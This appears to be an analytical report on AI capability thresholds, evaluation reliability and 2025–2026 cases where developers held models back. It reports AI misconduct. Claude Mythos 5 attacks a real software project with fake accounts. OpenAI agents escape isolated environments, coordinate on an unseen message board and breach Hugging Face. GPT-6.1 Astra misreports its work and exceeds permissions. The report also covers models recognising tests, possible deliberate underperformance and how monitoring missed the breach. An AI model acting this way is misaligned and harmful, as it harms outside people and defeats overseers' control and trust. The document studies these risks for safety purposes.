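The third reason was based on a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the rate of progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply a power of about 0.19, because 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold uplift would then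 speed up progress by only about 30%, but with a power of 0.5 it would double it. The conclusion therefore depends on an exponent that Anthropic presents as an estimate, and on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

Finally, Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it checked only positive claims. It could have missed many small contributions that nobody reported, which could add up to a considerable speed-up.

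Together, these reasons make it fairly unlikely that AI had doubled the pace of progress by April 2026. They are weaker evidence that the policy's standard wasn't met, because it requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. That standard is closer to "cannot rule out" than to "has been shown", so the company should count secret evidence and a rough exponent against itself when it decides.

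Reviewers with access to non-public material may still disagree with Anthropic. METR saw such material as well as the company's February 2026 risk report, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

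## When the same score stops meaning the same thing

Using a fixed threshold also assumes that a given score always corresponds to the same amount of danger. That assumption can fail even if models improve at a steady rate. A test may become too easy, its answers may get into the training data, or models may behave differently because they recognise it. After the test, new tools can make a model more capable, and new defences can make the same capability less dangerous.

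### Tests that fill up

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 browser flaws, reached that point in about four months. Claude Mythos Preview led at the launch in May 2026, according to gentic.news. With occasional human hints, it averaged 9.90 points out of 16 and fully exploited 21 of the flaws. By 1 September, Astra had a perfect score. OpenAI had changed the scoring slightly, but that accounts for only a small part of the rise. A developer that tests every six months might get to use such a benchmark only once.

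To see what saturation does to a threshold, suppose a test has 100 tasks and the alert threshold is 50%. At first, safe models solve 30% of the tasks on average and dangerous ones 70%. Later models get better at this kind of task without becoming dangerous, so the average for safe models rises to 60% and then 95%. The gap in ability stays roughly the same, because a dangerous model's odds of solving a task are always a little over five times those of a safe one.

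| Average scores, safe and dangerous | False alarms at 50% | Threshold that balances the errors | False alarms there | Misses there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | under 0.01% | 50% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 60% and 89% | 98% | 77% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% and 99% | 100% | 98% | 12% | 8% |

Once safe models average 95%, practically every model scores above the threshold. If one model in ten was dangerous before the test, about one in ten of those above the threshold is dangerous, so the developer has learned almost nothing. Raising the threshold to 98% helps, but errors are still far more common than they were at the start because the scores are bunched near the maximum.

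Mistakes in the test also matter more there. If two of the 100 tasks are impossible and the developer doesn't know it, a model has to solve all the others to reach 98%, and the miss rate rises from 8% to 63%. OpenAI found, for example, that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, couldn't always trace a flaw to its cause, which limited how high scores could go.

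The obvious remedy is a harder test, but new tests aren't necessarily hard. For Astra, OpenAI added SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Its tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. Astra still solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, which left almost no room for a higher score the first time OpenAI reported the test in a system card.

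Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark stays useful longer because its challenges range from Easy to Elite. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges and 17% of Hard ones, while Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. The labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for models, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. There are only seven Elite challenges, so solving one would raise that score from zero to 14%.

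### Leaks and fresh tests

OpenAI suspected that ExploitBench was contaminated (material from the test had got into Astra's training data) as well as saturated, so it built its second set from 20 flaws disclosed after the training data's cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5% on this set, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original.

The new test is also harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. The original gives partial credit and combines a model's progress over five attempts, while the new one requires the model to run its own code, including in official releases of Chrome. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this, so a perfect score may be impossible. Sol's score was also too low because the benchmark cut it off after 300 turns. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

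A threshold has to change with the test. Based on its 11.5% score, Sol's odds of success were about 28 times lower on the new test than on the old one. If the same factor applied to every model, a 50% threshold on the old test would correspond to about 3.4% on the new one. OpenAI had no threshold for either test, but a developer that kept the threshold at 50% would have cleared Astra, which scored 39%, even though OpenAI judged the model Critical.

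Developers should therefore run at least one older model on every new test, as OpenAI did with Sol, or keep some common reference tasks in both versions. Either takes little time if the older model is still available. But one model gives only a rough conversion between old and new scores, and contamination distorts it. If Sol also saw some of the old flaws in training, its original score was too high and the converted threshold is too low.

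Fresh tasks take longer to collect. OpenAI's 20 flaws came from three months of disclosures, so collecting 100 at that rate would take 15 months. By then, newer models would probably have trained on the earliest flaws. Using only 20 tasks helps the developer avoid this contamination but makes the result less precise, since the 95% interval around Astra's score could extend about 21 points either way.

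Answers can also leak through the way evaluators build a test. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the models that exactly one was correct, but some intermediate versions inferred it from a test environment label containing "single_true". A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing, while the threshold was 30%. OpenAI also retired a DNA design test in which a prediction program, rather than a laboratory, supplied the answers. A strong model could have scored well by imitating the program's mistakes.

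The replacements use unpublished laboratory results, which a model can't have memorised. For one, researchers let viruses evolve alongside bacterial DNA and sequenced samples daily for 30 days. OpenAI could use existing data, but repeating such an experiment for a new test would take at least a month, plus the time to prepare the tasks.

Safety training can distort scores too, because it makes models refuse more questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores instead of counting them as right or wrong. Scored that way, Astra would get about 86% on OpenAI's 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, just below the figure OpenAI uses. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its reported biology scores mostly to extra refusals rather than greater ability. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse, avoids most of this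 problem, but the developer has to prepare and evaluate a second model.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly state in their reasoning that they are being tested. Apollo Research found such statements in 41.1% of its samples from Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a specific choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does little to estimate how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

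A simple calculation gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability r when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of its tests, evaluators will measure a rate of

r × (1 − a).

If the share of tests a model recognises, a, rises from 27.7% to 41.1%, the measured rate falls by 19% even though the model behaves no better in real use. Recognition could produce a very large improvement only if the model recognised almost every test. In one of Apollo's tasks, Sol falsified data in 36% of runs and Astra in 0.17%. Recognition alone could explain this difference only if Astra had recognised more than 99% of the tests. Astra mentioned being tested far less often than that, but a model can recognise a test without writing this down. Apollo had only three days for its evaluation and concluded that the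 low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

AISI had the same difficulty when it investigated an incident in its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

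In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

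A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better in these replays, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. They left Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

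The incident also shows that a model can mistake a real situation for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even if the model said it was in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that attacks when it believes nobody is real may be wrong. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is much weaker evidence of alignment, since the model may behave well only because it expects evaluators to look.

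For capability thresholds, the main concern is that a model may underperform on purpose. The developer should include this possibility in q, the chance that a dangerous model scores like a safe one.

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions and had Astra continue them with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76% in the original sessions. When another model was shown a real session and a replay and asked to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

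Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in these replays. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model had shown awareness of a test, the reduction was 57%. The improvement therefore isn't explained by test awareness that the models showed, although awareness they didn't show could still explain it. Replays need past sessions, so they can't cover uses that don't exist yet. Monitoring a model in real use would cover those, but it provides evidence only after the model can already do harm.

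### Gains after release

A test covers a model with particular tools and a particular amount of computation, all of which can improve after release. OpenAI launched Astra with an experimental feature that lets it keep notes and search its earlier work when a long coding session no longer fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once. The company planned to make this feature the default within weeks. On 29 September, 26 days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix to it about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Both the feature and the agents could help Astra with longer tasks without a new model.

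Further training can have a similar effect. Barnett and Thiergart cite improvements made after a model's main training that raised its performance to the level of much larger models. They also point out that a better way to draw out a model's abilities could improve early-warning skills and dangerous ones at the same time. Such a method could affect every model already in use, including those a developer cleared a year earlier.

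A verdict of "below the threshold" should therefore have an expiry date. Suppose a model is two doublings below the danger threshold when its developer releases it, and better tools add one doubling a year. The verdict then holds for two years at most. But a new tool that added 2.8 doublings, as the higher token limit did in AISI's hacking tests, would invalidate it immediately.

Retesting on a schedule catches gradual gains, but it can take a lot of time. A developer that retests four deployed models every six months, with each retest taking a month, needs eight months of evaluation work a year. It could save most of that time by running a small set of reference tasks after every major change in tools, and a full retest only if the scores jump. This wouldn't catch tools that customers build privately, so the developer would still need some full retests.

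Retesting is most useful when the developer can still act on the result. A company can restrict access to a model it runs on its own servers, or add monitoring, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that the safeguard might not survive further training. Evaluators of an open-weight model should therefore try retraining it before release and leave a larger margin below the threshold.

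### When the world changes

The danger of a capability also depends on how well potential victims can defend themselves. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench have patches, so a model's ability to exploit them becomes less dangerous as people update their browsers. OpenAI defines its Critical cyber threshold by attacks on hardened real-world systems, and these attacks get harder as the systems improve. Astra broke into the hardened browser of September 2026, but it might fail a year later, especially if defenders had used similar models to find and fix the flaws.

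A developer could reasonably relax its safeguards in that case, but it would first need a new expert trial on current software. OpenAI's trials on a browser and an operating system took Astra up to 53 hours in total, not counting the experts' preparation and checks. That is short compared with most evaluation intervals. The developer also has to consider how quickly people install updates, because a successful defence of the newest browser doesn't protect people still using an old one.

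Open-weight models have the opposite effect. They reach the level of the leading closed models some months later, and attackers can then remove their safeguards. Suppose a developer holds back a model for H months and an open-weight model with the same capability appears after L months. The hold keeps the capability from attackers for the shorter of H and L. If H is nine months and L is six, the last three months do little to prevent misuse, although the closed model may still be cheaper or easier to use.

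This assumes that open-weight developers catch up at the same speed whatever the leading company does. If they catch up partly by training on the outputs of its released model, holding that model back also slows them down, and the hold gains more than L months. If they mostly rely on their own research, the hold gains at most L months. A developer that wants to justify a long hold on these grounds should say which case it expects.

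The months gained are most valuable if defenders use them. If defenders need eight months to fix their systems and a comparable open-weight model is released after six, even an indefinite hold will leave them two months short. Giving defenders early access during the hold may help more than extending the hold, because they could find flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

Open-weight models weaken only some of the reasons for a hold. If the danger is that a closed model could act against its developer's wishes, the existence of a similar open model doesn't make the closed one safer to use inside the company. Safeguards on the closed model can still be worthwhile if the open one is less reliable at the dangerous task.

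Restricting access to specialised tools becomes less effective when general models can rebuild them. SecureBio asked Astra's helpful-only version to recreate biology AI models from their published papers. On six tasks, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. AISI has tested the same ability in coding agents because it matters for access controls. Six tasks are too few for a firm estimate, but a developer that withholds such a tool while publishing the full method may gain very little time.

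A developer can track these changes by running its reference tasks on each leading open-weight model as it appears. Automated comparisons take only days and show how much longer a hold can keep a capability scarce. If an open-weight model has already caught up, the developer still has to decide whether its threshold is meant to limit the total danger or only the danger its own model adds. The first aim gives it a reason to put more effort into defences, and the second gives it a reason to release the model.

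## What developers did when models neared their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide what to do with models that might have crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released such a model with stronger safeguards and no announced delay. In 2026, both companies held models back, either because of a test or because their models had already attacked somebody.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

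Anthropic decided to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had the test results. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use such weapons. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the biology tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after Sonnet 3.7 launched in February, Anthropic decided to give its next leading model stronger safeguards even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and expected to need several attempts to get the safeguards right.

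That left about three months, although Anthropic had a head start because its researchers had published the main technique in January. The technique uses classifiers, which are separate models that read what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so copying such a large file would take a thief a long time.

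Anthropic divides its tests into "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that a model lacks the capability, and "rule-in" tests, where a high score shows that it has it. Most were rule-out tests, since rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants. Opus 4's results on the main biology tests were mixed.

| Test | Threshold set in advance | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning by people with and without the model | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× |
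| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% on the graders' scale, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. Everyone's plan contained critical failures. The ratio of the two averages, 2.53, was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the capability.

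This was sensible given how small the groups were. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way for the internet-only group's average of 25%, and an average of 22.5% would have raised the ratio to 2.8. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it could not have been met either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

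On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the line for ruling the capability in, yet Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic tested at the same time, scored between the two lines on both virology tasks. Anthropic released it under the older, weaker safeguards because its results overall were much closer to Sonnet 3.7's. So Anthropic weighed its results together as evidence, much as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Anthropic explains this only in part in the system card, because it keeps some of the thresholds and results secret.

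In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company wasn't certain of a severe risk but hadn't ruled one out. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as it gets closer to a threshold. Because the safeguards were ready, the uncertainty didn't have to delay the launch. This is the only case here in which an alert about one model gave the developer enough time to prepare for the next.

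### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. The model performed much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, and Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from all public use. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution, and it turned out to be harmless.

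Anthropic had acted on a doubt with Opus 4, but the evidence about Mythos Preview was much more specific. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had already done the dangerous part of the work, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

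Anthropic stated, however, that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it to withhold the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an essay by a critic, argues that the policy did require a risk analysis and that Anthropic published it later than the policy allowed. The critic interprets the system card as treating the restricted launch as a public deployment, which would mean the requirement applied even though few organisations had access.

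The general hold lasted 63 days. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive areas of biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how fast this was, since less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, described the release as "deliberately more conservative".

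Anthropic ended the hold once it had new safeguards, without waiting for software makers to finish their repairs. It could do this because it kept the less restricted version separate. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic has widened this group since April, adding about 150 organisations in one expansion. The public got most of the model's abilities after nine weeks, while its strongest cyber and biology abilities remain restricted.

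This arrangement depends on the safeguards far more than a full hold does. While Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, an outsider could get access only by stealing it or finding a dishonest partner. After the release of Fable 5, anyone with an account could try to get past its safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

OpenAI's first training pause followed an attack by its own models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first signs to May, when the company was training several research models it didn't plan to release. On 26 May, an agent running on one of these models got onto the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. Around the same time, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and saw that agents were using a message board to leave messages for one another. The leaders responsible for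 security didn't learn of the message board or understand what it meant.

On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route, rebuilt the affected software and let cybersecurity evaluations resume. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access. They were working on ExploitGym, a very hard test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198.

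Some agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems. By 11 July they were running code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. Two days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had caused the incident.

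Detection came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and eight days after the first code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI already used monitors that read its models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but they weren't running on these evaluations. When it later applied its current monitors to the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company now requires it for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model of Sol's level or above uses tools.

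OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it improved isolation and extended its monitoring, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that other work continued, so this was narrower than the word "pause" implies.

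No evaluation threshold triggered this response. OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The attack happened during a capability test, in which evaluators deliberately reduce safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Such a test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, and more capable models need better isolation before testing starts.

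### Astra, August and September 2026

On 6 August, 18 days after detecting the break-in, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, meaning roughly the ability to attack many well-defended systems without human help. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day and said it would ask government agencies and some safety organisations to test the model.

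OpenAI had also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to a finished model, whereas OpenAI was delaying Astra's development as well as its release.

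OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. It first had to put its new security requirements in place, study the behaviour of models in smaller runs, check that the safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended. If the hold began on the day OpenAI detected the break-in, it lasted 40 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

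On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The new evidence included the expert trials on a browser and an operating system, and an updated version of the ExploitBench benchmark. OpenAI had restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before reaching this conclusion. It had applied its strictest security rules to Astra since 7 August, when it could not yet rule Critical out, so the firmer conclusion didn't change what the run needed.

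The 25 days are a useful measure of what a developer loses by acting before it is sure. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 17% in that period. If the later evidence had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have lost about four weeks on one product and some research time.

OpenAI also didn't extend the hold after confirming its doubts. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days. The limited release came 27 days after OpenAI announced its doubts and two days after it confirmed them.

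OpenAI ended the hold because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

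These are large improvements, but neither figure shows that the remaining risk is small. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring, so the true figure is probably lower. The perfect result on the simulated attack is hard to interpret because Astra often recognises tests. OpenAI hadn't published a refusal rate or a misbehaviour rate that Astra had to meet before release.

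OpenAI kept one part of the hold in place by giving only a small group of "alpha testers" access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the others. The company planned to expand access once it was confident that the model helped defenders while limiting the potential for misuse. It also had a commercial reason to expand, since it regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

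### Incident first, evaluation second

Critics objected that OpenAI slowed down only after its models had broken into another company. Anthropic was open to the same criticism because it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked for the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

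OpenAI says it slowed down for two separate reasons, the incident and the evidence about Astra, and that Astra took no part in the attack. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also argued that the safeguards already on its customers' models would have prevented the incident.

The dates mostly support the critics, because OpenAI had begun to slow down before the evaluation alarm went off. The company wrote on 1 September that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems, and a spokesperson told reporters the same day that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". In the first week of August, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The alarm came at the end of that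 week. It did lead OpenAI to extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, bring in the strictest security rules and add time before the release.

This doesn't show that OpenAI's thresholds were too high, because the company had deployed its first High model in February, about six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical. If it had treated High as an alert for Critical, it would have had far more lead time than the 27 days it needed. It did use those months to strengthen protections against misuse by customers with each new release, but the monitoring and isolation of its own tests didn't keep up, and its models broke out during those tests.

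Because of the July incident, OpenAI had already spent over two weeks improving its isolation and monitoring when it found out in August how capable Astra was. Without the incident, it would have been testing Astra, which was better at hacking than Sol, with the same gaps in its defences. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair, although it harmed another company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

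On 28 September, 25 days after launching Astra, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had intended to launch it in October and would now focus on making later models safer. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay. By 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

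GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do, but in this case the company held a model back because of how it tended to behave, and the reported comparison was with the previous model. This kind of comparison is practical because nobody knows what absolute rate of dishonesty would be acceptable. It also makes each model the standard for the next, so if a developer accepted a small decline in honesty because it was within the test's margin of error, the next version would be compared with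 a lower standard.

This is the clearest case of internal tests stopping a release without a reported incident involving that model. But the week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

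Outside experts approved of the decision but could say little about whether it was correct. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

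Barez also warned that if OpenAI trains the next model to do better on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, higher scores may show only that the model has learned to pass those tests. A developer that ends a hold because scores have improved should therefore include some tests that it didn't use to fix the model.

### Anthropic's delay, November 2026

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was pausing general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the pause gives researchers six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards, so it would end about 11 January 2027. Amodei said the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

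The immediate reason was that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also delayed full internal use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. This approach reverses the usual burden of proof, because under a capability threshold somebody first has to suspect that the model is dangerous. Anthropic instead assumed that a more capable model needs better protection, and held the model back until the protection was good enough.

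This approach has an advantage when capability tests no longer give clear answers, as in biology. Developers can attack their own classifiers thousands of times and count the failures without endangering anyone, whereas they can't safely test a weapons plot this way. But the result is useful to outsiders only if the company publishes the standard the classifiers must meet. Amodei gave a date for reviewing the delay but didn't give a failure rate that the classifiers had to reach.

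One change at Anthropic could partly compensate for this. The company has placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture inside the company, with "employee-like access" to its models. They may be able to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough, even if the public can't. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. That would catch a serious fault that shows up quickly, but OpenAI needed longer than that to confirm its suspicions about Astra.

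### The cases compared

The earlier worked example set response time at five months, but the actual times in these cases were shorter. Anthropic had the Opus 4 safeguards ready about three months after deciding to use them. It released a safeguarded Mythos-class model after nine weeks, and OpenAI released Astra after four weeks. These are probably low estimates, because all three efforts built on existing safeguards and each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

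Even a one-month response can come too late if a developer tests only every six months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, an alert at a quarter of the danger level gives 7.2 months of lead time, but six months between tests, one month of evaluation and one month of response add up to eight. With tests every three months, the developer could take three months to respond and still finish just in time.

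| Case | Trigger | Standard of proof | Length of hold | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Clear gains on biology tests | Could not rule out | No announced delay | Stronger safeguards, ready at launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Thousands of serious flaws found in real software | Ability shown in practice | 63 days until a safeguarded model of the same class, with the less restricted version still limited | Safeguards against cyber and biological misuse |
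| OpenAI's training runs, July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Harm had already happened | Two weeks for models intended for release, up to 40 days for the largest run | Better isolation and monitoring, plus evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| Astra, August 2026 | Cyber tests and expert assessments | Could not rule out, then confirmed after 25 days | 27 days until first release, with advanced cyber features limited after that | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient |
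| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest and more likely to exceed permission than its predecessor | Shown in internal tests | Planned release dropped | None announced |
| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Safeguards not yet shown to be adequate | Six weeks, with a possible extension | Satisfactory progress by January |

No numerical threshold decided any of these cases. The Opus 4 decision came closest, because Anthropic had set thresholds in advance, but some of the model's results were above them and others below. If Anthropic had relied on the planning trial alone, it would have treated the risk as acceptable, so it was more cautious than that trial's threshold required.

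A company's judgement is harder to defend when it ends a hold, because by then the company has a finished product and a reason to sell it. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate, but outsiders can't tell whether it would also have released the model on 3 September with a rate of 85%.

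## Who may move the threshold, and what competition does to it

A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and six of those revisions changed at least one danger threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

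### Fixed in advance or judged at the time

The main reason to fix a threshold in advance is that a company is least impartial about a model just before release. By then it has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to launch. If the threshold is already public, staff who want to hold the model back can point to a promise, and those who want to release it have to break that promise openly. Outsiders can also compare the evaluation result with the threshold, which they can't do if the company decides afterwards what the result means.

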